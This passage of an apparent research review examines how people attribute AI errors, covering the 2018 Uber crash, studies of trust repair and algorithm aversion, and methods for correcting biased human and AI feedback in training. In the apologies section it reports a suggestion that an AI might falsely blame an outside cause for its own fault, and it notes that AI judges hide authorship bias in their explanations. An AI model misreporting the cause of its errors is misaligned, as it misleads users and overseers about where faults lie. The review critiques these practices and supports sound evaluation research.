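In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. As Awad and Levine recount, the car's system determined too late that it should brake, then failed to brake, and the backup driver also braked too late. Press coverage focused on the driver's distraction. A county prosecutor decided not to charge Uber criminally, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

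The US National Transportation Safety Board published a more complicated account in 2019. It gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks poorly and supervising its drivers too little. The software had detected the woman several seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

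The same crash could therefore enter a database in several ways.

| Cause | What the record might say | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The backup driver was looking at a phone | Discipline, retrain or monitor drivers |
| Model | The software did not recognize a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Fix the software in every car that uses it |
| Data | The system had seen too few people walking bicycles across roads at night | Collect more examples and retrain the system |
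| Organization | Uber relied on one driver to catch errors and had disabled another safeguard | Add a second safeguard and review safety before testing on public roads |

The data explanation is only a plausible guess, and the Board did not list it as a cause. The other three explanations can all be true at once. The but-for test doesn't narrow them down to one, since the woman might have survived if the driver had been watching or if the software had recognized her in time.

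The choice of which cause to record matters most for predicting the next crash. The fault in the model was the one most likely to recur, because every other car with the same software would have had the same difficulty with a person in the same position. Another backup driver might well have stopped paying attention too, as the drivers in the two Tesla crashes apparently did. Someone who reads only "distracted driver" in the record could wrongly conclude that the danger ended when that driver left the job.

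The choice of category also affects a database's totals. A coder who files the crash under "human error" counts it with ordinary accidents, such as one caused by a texting driver, instead of filing it under "perception failure", where it would add to the evidence against automated driving. If coders regularly choose "human error" when a person was present, the database will make AI systems look safer than they are and their supervisors look more careless.

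### An experiment on incident reports

No published experiment seems to have compared the reports people write when an AI makes an error with those they write when a person makes the same error. Blame ratings from other studies are only a rough substitute, because someone who rates the AI's blame at 60 and the supervisor's at 70 still has to decide what to write in the report.

A suitable experiment would recruit people who file incident reports at work and give them identical evidence about the swapped digits in the quarterly report: the invoice, the wrong total, a log of what happened and the late payment that followed. Half would read that a colleague had prepared the figures, and half that an AI assistant had. They would decide whether to file a report, write it, and recommend a remedy. They would estimate the chance of the same error next quarter only after finishing these tasks, so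 that the question could not influence what they wrote.

The researchers would also need to vary what participants are told about how often the error recurs, much as in the suggested test of preference labels. One group would learn that the error happened every time, another would learn that it was rare, and a third would not be told how often it happened. If people assume that AI errors are fixed faults, the reports about the assistant and the colleague should differ most in the third group, and much less in the other two.

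Two coders would then classify the cause given in each report without knowing whether it was about the assistant or the colleague. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder attributes 60% of the errors to whoever prepared the figures and 40% to the invoice. They would agree 52% of the time by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they agree on 76% of the reports, kappa is 0.24 / 0.48, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A lower kappa for the reports about the assistant would suggest that people describe the causes of AI errors less clearly, and that counts of those causes are less reliable.

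Two more groups could test Elish's argument. Both would read that a supervisor had approved the wrong total, but one would read that the total came from the assistant and the other that it came from the colleague. If participants named the supervisor as the cause more often in reports about the assistant, the pattern that Nyilasy and colleagues found in ratings would extend to written records.

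## Which interventions bring trust closer to actual reliability?

Most tested interventions make people more willing to use an algorithm, which improves their decisions only if the algorithm is usually better than they are. To bring trust closer to reliability, an intervention has to make people rely on AI more where it is right and less where it is wrong. Teaching people where a model tends to fail comes closest to this, but the evidence for it is still limited.

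Suppose the supervisor has to add up 100 typed invoices and 100 handwritten ones, and gets 85% of each kind right without help. The assistant gets 95% of the typed ones right but only 65% of the handwritten ones. The table shows how many correct totals to expect if the supervisor uses the assistant for some invoices, chosen at random within each kind, and adds up the rest.

| Invoices given to the assistant | Typed, correct | Handwritten, correct | Total correct |
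|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind | 90 | 75 | 165 |
| 80% of each kind | 93 | 69 | 162 |
| 80% of typed, 20% of handwritten | 93 | 81 | 174 |

Using the assistant more for all invoices makes the results slightly worse. If it got 80% of the handwritten invoices right, it would be more accurate than the supervisor on average, and using it more for all invoices would help. But using it mainly for typed invoices would still help more, giving 177 correct totals instead of 174.

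Researchers have tried to change what people believe about a system's errors by giving them evidence that it improves or an apology that names a cause. Letting people adjust the output, or describing the algorithm as the usual choice, mainly changes how willing they are to use it. Teaching people about a model's weak points is meant to change which tasks they use it for.

### Showing that a system improves

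If people avoid algorithms because they think algorithms can't learn, seeing one improve should make them more willing to use it. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 452 people in the US who imagined managing a call center. Participants forecast a day's call volume from facts such as the day of the week and recent sales. They made eight practice forecasts, then a ninth that determined their bonus.

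Some participants practiced alone and saw the adviser's forecast only in the final round. Others saw the adviser's forecast and the true number in every practice round. The adviser was either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", but the forecasts were the same. For some participants, the adviser's error fell from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the last. For others, it averaged 5.5% and also ended at 4.5%, with no such improvement. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice in their final forecast.

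| Adviser | Not seen in practice | Seen, not improving | Seen, improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Prediction software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Participants who had watched the steady software make errors gave it much less weight than those who had never seen it perform. Those who had watched the improving software gave it a weight of 0.64, significantly more than the steady software got, even though the improving software had the worse record, averaging a 6.3% error during practice. Participants may have expected it to keep getting better, although its error had fallen by only 0.3 percentage points over the last two rounds.

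Whether this brought reliance closer to the right level depends on how good the participants' own forecasts were. In a pretest with a similar task, people missed by 5.5% on average. If their errors were unrelated to the adviser's, and the adviser missed by 4.5%, the best weight on its advice would be roughly:

5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²) = 0.60

By this rough estimate, people used the improving software about as much as they should have and the steady software too little. The demonstration therefore probably helped, but only because the improving software was good enough to justify relying on it more. Participants might have responded the same way to software that had improved from terrible to bad.

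The work of Reich and colleagues and the results for "learning" labels in *Preventing algorithm aversion* support the same conclusion. But a label is easier to misuse than a demonstration, because people have to take it on trust, and it is misleading if the deployed system doesn't learn. Berger and colleagues distinguish between systems that developers train only before release and systems that keep learning afterward, like the improving software in their experiment. Most language models are closer to the first kind. A supervisor who reads that the assistant "learns from its mistakes" might correct the swapped digits once, stop checking that invoice, and miss the same error when it returns the next day. It would be more useful to say which faults the latest update fixed and how the developer tested the fixes.

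### Apologies and explanations

An apology can name a cause directly, but it is unclear whether apologies restore trust. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviewed experiments with robots and found three in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they did not, and one in which they damaged it.

The cause given in an apology may explain some of this disagreement. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary, describes two experiments from the paper *Apologizing artificial intelligence*. Participants judged people's weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. After some accurate estimates, the adviser made a large error, then either said nothing, apologized, apologized and blamed its own limitations, or apologized and blamed something outside itself.

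After an error and an apology, people gave the AI's advice 0.45 less weight and the human expert's advice 0.34 less. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance. In a weight-estimation task, blaming an outside cause restored more reliance than blaming the AI. According to the summary, people may assume that an AI's competence is fixed and so see an internal fault as permanent.

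This fits Weiner's theory, but the wording of the apologies makes it a weak test. The internal apology gave the cause as the tool not yet supporting certain features of the image, and implied that it would improve. The external apology gave the cause as a lack of similar images in the information given to the AI. Taken literally, either cause would produce another error on the next image of that kind, so neither apology gave people a good reason to rely on the AI again.

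The effect could also do harm if the explanation is false. According to OwnYourAI, the paper suggests that blaming an outside cause for an internal fault might sometimes be acceptable, for example to keep the user of a navigation aid calm. But if the assistant blames a smudged invoice for an error it also makes on clean ones, the supervisor will check the wrong invoices.

Blaming something else doesn't always work better either. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study, the 37 participants thought AI agents were more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted the blame than when they shifted it to others. *Trust repair after failures in online health consultation services*, an experiment by Chen, Luo and Yin with 512 participants, suggests that the better choice depends on how humanlike an AI doctor seems and what kind of support it gives. The studies tested different systems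 and measured different outcomes, so they don't support a general rule about whom an AI should blame.

Explanations look more promising than expressions of regret. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, though this doesn't mean they would rely on the chatbot again. TU Dortmund reports an experiment in which 261 people saw a conversational AI fail. Explanations and humanlike repair strategies restored trust about equally, but explanations led more people to keep using the system. Whether those people were right to keep using it depends on how likely it was to fail again. An explanation would help most if it were true and specific enough to act on, such as a warning that the assistant often misreads smudged columns.

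### Letting people adjust the output

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up to their original aversion experiments. Participants predicted students' scores on a math test or ranked US states by airline passengers. They knew the model's average error and had to choose between its forecasts and their own for 20 cases. Some could use the model only as it was, while others could adjust each forecast by a few points, or change 10 of the 20 as much as they liked.

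| Task | Participants | No changes | Small changes to every forecast | Any changes to 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math scores, in a lab | 288 | 32% | 76% | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% | 77% |
| Math scores, online | 816 | 47% | 70% | – |

The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts made little difference to how many chose to use it. In the last experiment, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% did when they could adjust them by up to 2. Those with the 10-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 5 on average.

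A further experiment, with 818 people, tested how they responded to seeing the model's errors. For the first ten cases, some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. After learning how far off the forecasts had been, only those who couldn't adjust them became significantly less satisfied with the method. In the next round, 12% of this group chose to rely on the model completely, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts. Some control therefore seems to protect trust from the effects of seeing errors, at least over 20 forecasts.

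This intervention also has the best evidence that it improves decisions. People who could make small adjustments to the model's forecasts had smaller average errors than those who could not, although the difference was only marginally significant in the airline task. They did better because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants' adjustments often made its forecasts worse. In the airline task, 77% chose the model when they could change half of its forecasts freely, yet that group was no more accurate than the group that could change nothing, because some of those who chose the model made large changes that canceled out its advantage.

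Limiting the size of adjustments prevents this, but it also stops people from correcting large errors. A supervisor who could change each total by at most $50 could not fix the swapped digits, which made the expense total wrong by $180. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply chain companies in which experts' large adjustments made forecasts more accurate while their small ones did not help. A limit there would have left only the adjustments that didn't help. Limits make most sense when the user has no information that the model lacks.

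People who use a chatbot to write a report can already edit every word, so they have more control than Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants. This might make them more tolerant of the chatbot's errors, but it doesn't help them find those errors.

### Making the algorithm the usual choice

People may also judge an algorithm's error harshly because they see the algorithm as the newer method. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* by changing which method was established. In one study, 594 people read about college admissions, and in another, 605 read about quality control for loudspeakers. The established method, either people or algorithms, had been used for ten years, handled 85% of similar work and was essential to the system.

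Participants then read about a test in which one method missed 16 of 30 students who had failed to graduate, or 12 of 30 faulty speakers. The table shows how many still recommended that method.

| Scenario | Usual method | Recommended people after their errors | Recommended algorithms after their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | People | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 18% | 19% |
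| Loudspeakers | People | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 7% | 31% |

Describing algorithms as the usual method removed the preference for people in admissions and reversed it for loudspeakers. Participants still considered the algorithm's errors more serious, but by a smaller margin. In admissions, the gap in ratings of how serious and worrying the errors were fell from 0.78 to 0.31 on a 6-point scale, mostly because participants rated the human officer more harshly rather than the algorithm more leniently.

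Some of the change may be reasonable. If most colleges have used algorithms for ten years, the algorithms probably work fairly well, and replacing something essential is difficult. But the error rate was the same throughout, and the framing would protect a bad method as effectively as a good one. In the admissions study, the established algorithm had missed more than half of the students it was supposed to find. As chatbots become a normal part of office work, people may grow more tolerant of chatbots' errors whether or not those errors become rarer.

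The broader research has a similar limitation. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments and found that interventions reduced algorithm aversion by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55 standard deviations (Hedges' g).

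Capogrosso and colleagues consider it especially promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful and to present the task as more objective. Neither approach helps users identify wrong answers. Reducing aversion helps when people are rejecting a better algorithm, but the same methods could also persuade a supervisor to trust the assistant with handwritten invoices.

### Teaching people where a model fails

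The supervisor in the invoice example would benefit most from learning that the assistant is bad at reading handwriting. An earlier research project tried to teach users facts like this by automatically finding a model's weak points and describing them in plain language. The lessons improved people's accuracy when they worked with an image recognition model, but not when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

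One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues sorted test questions into groups, such as school subjects or specific math skills, and calculated two figures for each group:

coverage = errors in the group / all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Suppose the assistant gets 60 of 1,000 invoices wrong, including 24 of the 64 handwritten ones. A lesson about handwritten invoices then has a coverage of 40% (24 of the 60 errors) and an error ratio of 0.6 (24 wrong to 40 right). A useful lesson needs both figures to be fairly high. One with low coverage prevents few errors, and one with a low error ratio discourages people from using the assistant for work it usually does well.

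Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching to users if the model got at least a third of them wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). On a set of 4,900 school math problems, five such groups contained 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. A user who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of most of GPT-4o's errors, although narrower or differently defined groups might have revealed more.

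Finding the patterns automatically was harder. Stringham and colleagues rated how well the descriptions from four methods matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, often scored close to 4. The method from the earlier project never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. The earlier lessons may therefore have failed partly because they were inaccurate.

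The earlier project may also have used the wrong measure of success. It counted how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help, but someone can know the AI will probably be wrong and still have no better answer. Stringham and colleagues instead tested whether people could tell when to use the AI. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 questions, studied the earlier project's lessons and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

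The average hides some large losses. The table shows how accurately participants anticipated the model's failures in selected subjects.

| Subject | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants seem to have applied some of the lessons to questions they didn't fit. Any warning about a type of task carries this risk, because the user has to recognize the type. A supervisor who learns that the assistant struggles with "complicated invoices" may avoid using it on long invoices that it reads correctly, and trust it on short ones with smudged figures that it misreads.

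The study also had no group that judged the questions twice without the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again. But it measured something closer to calibrated trust than the other experiments did. Its results suggest that accurate lessons could help people rely on a language model selectively, but they don't show that this improves decisions. To make better decisions at work, the supervisor also needs another way to get the handwritten totals right, and new lessons whenever an update changes the assistant's weak points.

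## How can human feedback be corrected for raters' beliefs about the AI?

Developers can correct for some of these beliefs by hiding who produced an answer, asking separate questions about an error and its cause, and adjusting for differences between raters. A belief that all raters share is much harder to correct for, because their answers agree. To detect it, developers need an outside standard, such as checked answers or repeated runs of the same input.

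### Before rating

The simplest correction is to hide the source of the work from raters. The raters who built *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), for example, judged critiques without seeing where each one came from. This removes the effect of the source label itself, which matters most when people compare AI output with human work.

Hiding the source doesn't stop raters from guessing it, and small clues can reveal it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three AI judges identical documents under different filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude.md", and the judges' scores changed. A developer who hides the source should therefore also remove filenames and any model names.

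Hiding whether an AI wrote an answer can't help when raters know that all the answers are AI output. A general dislike of AI cancels out when they compare two chatbot answers, but the belief that a visible mistake reveals a lasting flaw in the AI lowers the rating of only the answer with the mistake. Raters would hold that belief with or without a label. Hiding which model wrote each answer is still worthwhile, because a model with a reputation for poor arithmetic might otherwise lose points on answers that contain no errors.

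If developers can't hide what the raters are judging, they can try to make the raters' beliefs about it more accurate. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect preference labels. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car. Both videos in each pair showed legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

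People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (Cliff's delta of 0.31). If there were no ties, a randomly chosen person from the first group would lean further toward caution than one from the second about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

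The participants who had seen crashes may have been right to prefer caution, since a fast route along a cliff is a good choice only for a car that can follow it exactly. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with an agent that crossed a grid beside a cliff and sometimes moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness they tried. At the other level, 10%, assuming perfect control worked better (3.11 compared with 1.47).

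Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's current behavior before they start. For a chatbot, this might be 20 attempts at the same kind of sum. Showing only the successes would replace one of the raters' false beliefs with another.

### During rating

A single verdict on an answer combines how bad an error is with what the rater thinks it says about the AI. Separate questions can keep these apart. For the swapped digits in the quarterly report, a rater could answer three:

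1. How much less useful does this error make the summary?
2. What do you think caused it? ("I can't tell" should be one of the options.)
3. If the assistant did this task 20 more times, how often would it make the same error?

Raters should answer the question about usefulness first, so that thinking about causes can't influence their answer. Only that answer should count toward the preference label. The other two answers are useful to the people who maintain the assistant.

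Asking separate questions can also show which ratings a belief affects. In the advice experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, participants rated several kinds of empathy as well as overall quality. An AI label lowered the average rating for emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. A developer who had asked only about quality would not have learned that the label made readers see less emotional empathy in the advice.

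However, raters may not answer the questions independently. A person's overall impression often affects every rating they give, which is known as a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits AI markers of essays for the same problem. A rater who is sure that the assistant can't add may call the swapped digits a more serious error than someone who thinks they were a slip. The developer can check for this by comparing raters who saw the same error but made different forecasts. If those who expect 20 repeats also rate the error as much more serious, their forecasts may be affecting their ratings, or the reverse.

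There is no need to rely on forecasts when somebody can measure recurrence. Before anyone records a fixed fault, they should run the same input several times, each time in a new conversation with the same model version and settings. Suppose the rule is to record a recurring error if at least three of five reruns are wrong. If the reruns are independent, the chance of recording one depends on how often the assistant fails on that input:

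| How often the assistant fails on this input | Chance that at least three of five reruns are wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% |

The rule almost never classifies an ordinary slip as a fixed fault, and it detects most faults that appear nearly every time. It usually misses a fault that appears 30% of the time, so the record should give the count ("two of five") as well as the classification.

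Reruns measure how consistently a mistake recurs, but not its locus, which is whether the cause lies in the assistant or in the input. If an invoice is smudged, the assistant may misread it every time, and so might a colleague. A second set of reruns with a retyped invoice would help to distinguish these causes. If the assistant reads the clean copy correctly every time, the smudge is at least part of the cause.

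An incident form could separate observations from explanations in the same way, unlike the reporting schemes that include an early question about whose fault the harm was.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | The assistant reported a total of 4,310 as 4,130 |
| Harm | The company paid a supplier late |
| Conditions | Model version, instructions and original invoice (attached) |
| Reruns | Original invoice: wrong in four of five. Retyped invoice: wrong in none of five |
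| Possible causes | Smudged figure; assistant guesses at smudged figures; nobody checked the total |
| Expected recurrence | Likely with smudged invoices until the next update, based on the reruns |

The person who noticed the error would fill in only the first three fields, which keeps the form short for them. Someone with access to the assistant could fill in the rest. The form has room for several causes, so naming the supervisor who missed the error doesn't rule out the assistant as another cause. The observations remain usable even if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. But they can't show how the assistant would handle a different invoice, and a rerun after an update tests a different model.

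### Auditing with swapped labels

After collecting ratings, a developer can test whether beliefs about the source affected them. Haverals and Martin's experiment on Queneau's bus story, which compared true source labels with swapped ones, is a good template. Each participant saw only one kind of labeling, because anyone who saw more than one might have guessed the experiment's purpose. The two texts appeared in random order so that position couldn't favor either one.

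An audit measures the effect of a belief but doesn't remove it. Popov's results show why subtracting the average effect from every rating can fail. Each of the three AI judges scored four documents under six filenames, 152 times per combination, for a total of 10,944 scores on a scale from 0 to 10. The repeats were necessary because a judge's score for the same file could vary by half a point or more, while the typical effect of a filename was 0.1 to 0.2 points.

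On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored documents from "Chen" only 0.05 points lower than the same documents from "Sergey". But the difference ranged from 0.35 points lower on one document to 0.24 points higher on another. Adding 0.05 to every score for "Chen" would have widened the second gap to 0.29 points. The test used only four documents, all by Popov, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. An audit should test many different outputs and report how much the effect varies between them, because an average close to zero can hide large effects in both directions.

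The audit also has to vary the belief that could be affecting the ratings. If raters know that all the answers come from AI, swapping the labels "human" and "AI" would only confuse them. The developer could instead swap the names of two model versions, or tell some raters that the model is usually good at arithmetic and others that it is usually bad at it.

### Modeling differences between raters

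Statistical models can correct for raters who are careless or unusually strict. One of the oldest is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. It estimates the true labels and each rater's pattern of errors together, using items that several people have labeled (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026).

The calculation can start by giving each item a provisional label by majority vote. It then estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they agree with those labels, and recalculates the labels with more weight on the more accurate raters. Because this changes some of the labels, it repeats both steps until the results settle.

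Suppose three raters decide whether a summary contains a serious error. The model has estimated that two of them are right 70% of the time and the third 95% of the time, and that half of all summaries contain such an error. The first two say that this one does, and the third says that it doesn't. The probability of a serious error is:

(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95) = 22%

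The model therefore sides with the one accurate rater against the other two.

The many-facet Rasch model does something similar for scores. In the version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the chance that a summary gets one score rather than the score just below it depends on four quantities:

ln(P(higher score) / P(lower score)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is how strict the rater is, δ is how hard it is to score well on the aspect being rated (such as coherence), and τ is how hard it is to move up from that score. Suppose θ is 1 and both δ and τ are 0. A lenient rater (ρ = −0.5) would give the higher of the two scores 82% of the time, and a strict rater (ρ = 1) 50% of the time. If the strict rater scored most of one chatbot's answers, that chatbot would look worse than it was, and the model would correct for this.

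Correcting for differences between raters matters less when every rater scores every item. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored team proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 for the strictest to 5.36 for the most lenient. Because all four had scored every submission, adjusting for strictness left the teams' scores unchanged.

Neither model can detect a bias that all the raters share. In the earlier example, summary A deserves a reward of 1.0 but loses an extra 0.8 for its swapped digits. If every rater makes the same deduction, no rater looks unusually strict, and the Rasch model estimates the summary's quality as 0.2.

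The Dawid–Skene model fails in the same way. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and in 20 of these pairs the better answer contains a visible slip. The raters pick the better answer 95% of the time in the other 80 pairs, but only 5% of the time in these 20. Because they nearly always agree, the model estimates that each rater is 95% accurate. Their true accuracy is 77%, and the model mislabels nearly all of the 20 pairs.

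Several recent papers on AI judges describe how judges can agree because they share errors. *JABER* (2026) treats agreement between judges as a sign of either a correct label or a shared bias, and continues to consider both explanations as more judgments arrive. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that shared errors limit every test that uses human labels as the reference, because an AI judge that makes the same mistakes as people will agree with their labels.

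Comparing ratings with an outside standard can reveal mistakes that raters share. In the example with 100 pairs, experts with plenty of time could check 40 pairs, including some where one answer has a slip, and the raters' poor record on those would be obvious. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. This works best for facts, such as whether a total is wrong. Experts may disagree about how much a wrong total should count against an otherwise better summary, and they may share the raters' beliefs about AI.

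### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

Lang and Forré propose a more ambitious correction. Their method assigns a rater's feedback to what the rater believed the AI did, whereas ordinary training assigns it to what the AI actually did. If someone praises the robot hand that only seems to hold the ball, the developer should still learn that holding the ball is good.

Their model describes every piece of behavior by a list of features, such as whether some code is simple or contains a security vulnerability. Each feature has an actual strength in the behavior, a strength that the rater believes it has, and a weight for how much the rater likes or dislikes it. What the behavior is really worth to the rater, and the feedback the rater gives, are then:

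true value = sum of (actual strength × weight)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × weight)

The method infers the weights from the feedback and the believed strengths, then applies those weights to the actual strengths. This requires knowing both sets of strengths, and the main theory assumes that they are known.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater evaluates blocks of code. The feature strengths below are theirs, assuming that the rater is right about every block except the fifth. The feedback scores are invented to show the calculation.

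| Code block | What the rater believes it contains | What it actually contains | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerability 1, validity 1 | The same | −2 |
| 2 | Syntax error 1, validity 1 | The same | 1 |
| 3 | Simplicity 1, validity 1 | The same | 4 |
| 4 | Syntax error 3, validity 2 | The same | 0 |
| 5 | Validity 1 | Vulnerability 1, validity 1 | 3 |

Suppose the rater sees only blocks 2 to 5. The rater thinks block 5 is just valid code, so validity must have a weight of 3. Block 3 then gives simplicity a weight of 1, and block 2 gives syntax errors a weight of −2. Block 4 fits these weights, since 3 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = 0. But the weight of a vulnerability could be anything, because the rater never noticed one.

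Ordinary training on the same four scores would give a worse result. Block 5 contains a vulnerability but still scored 3, the value of valid code, so vulnerabilities would appear harmless. The belief model at least shows that the feedback contains no information about them.

Adding block 1, where the rater does notice the vulnerability, solves the problem. Its score of −2 means that a vulnerability has a weight of −5. Block 5 is therefore worth −2 to this rater, even though the rater gave it 3. Blocks 1 and 5 have identical features but different scores, so the best fit from ordinary training on all five blocks would give vulnerabilities a weight of −2.5, half the correct penalty.

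In general, developers can recover the true values if any change in the weights that leaves all the feedback unchanged also leaves the true value of every possible behavior unchanged. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. In practice, this usually means that the rater must notice each important feature at least some of the time. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. In another of their examples, a child rates stories, and the developers already know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, so three ratings are enough to find four weights.

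The theory covers raters' mistakes about what happened, but developers could extend it to some mistakes about causes. Suppose raters took 0.8 off summary A because they assumed that half of its other totals were wrong too. That assumption is about the summary's contents, so it can be one of the features. If a check shows that the other totals are all correct, the method restores the 0.8. If half of them are wrong, the deduction stays.

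The hard part is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations for the actual features. For the believed features, they suggest prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version that might overlook the same things as the evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model that can imitate a person's answers may not represent that person's beliefs internally. Asking raters directly what they think caused an error would be cruder but easier to check.

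No one seems to have tested the method directly in an experiment yet. Dandekar and colleagues came closest by showing that beliefs about an AI affect people's labels. But they studied beliefs about what the AI can do, and they didn't try to infer from the labels what people really wanted.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, any sufficiently capable AI trained on the evaluator's feedback will reproduce the evaluator's judgments instead of reporting the truth. The proof depends on a formal model of training, but it suggests that better AI won't compensate for predictable errors in feedback, which is a reason to keep trying to correct them.

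### Replacing people with AI raters

Developers could use AI raters, which they can run thousands of times with every clue about the source removed. In the experiment with logical fallacies by Nahar and colleagues, source labels made little difference to three AI judges, but the judges distinguished sound comments from flawed ones less sharply than people did. People who saw no labels rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than flawed ones, compared with 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

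Other experiments, like the Queneau study, found clear label effects in AI judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten language models chose ingredients for a story and then rated one another's choices on a 7-point scale. A set of choices averaged about 4.9 when it was labelled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when it was labelled as another model's. Who had really made the choices made almost no difference. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own work after the researchers allowed for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

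Hiding the source may therefore work even better for AI judges than for people. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, also found that models agreed closely with each other about statements with no stated source, but that this agreement broke down when sources were named. All the models agreed less with a statement when they were told its author was Chinese.

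Hiding an answer's source from judges is better than checking their explanations for bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges favored answers labeled as human over those labeled as AI, but did not mention authorship in their explanations.

AI judges also have biases that no label causes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models avoided applying harmful labels to text while others applied them too often, and that all the models it tested on political opinions made strong views look more neutral. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a Rasch model to compare AI and human raters of hateful comments. It fixed the comments' scores using human ratings, then estimated how strict each AI was on that scale. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to set a higher bar for calling a comment hateful (correlation 0.52). Because human ratings are the standard,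 this comparison would not reveal a bias that people and AI share.

Using several AI judges helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges, and r is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from small open models, r was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

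Errors were more closely correlated among the stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single model. If AI judges learned from people to treat a visible slip as a serious fault, a panel of them could make the same judgment almost unanimously.

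### When a correction removes a sound judgment

Raters who are harsh on an AI may be right. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, raters scored flawed comments lower when the comments carried an AI label, and those lower ratings were more accurate. A developer who assumed the gap was prejudice and raised those ratings would have made them less accurate. A swapped-label audit can show that the label affects ratings, but developers need an answer key to tell which ratings to trust.

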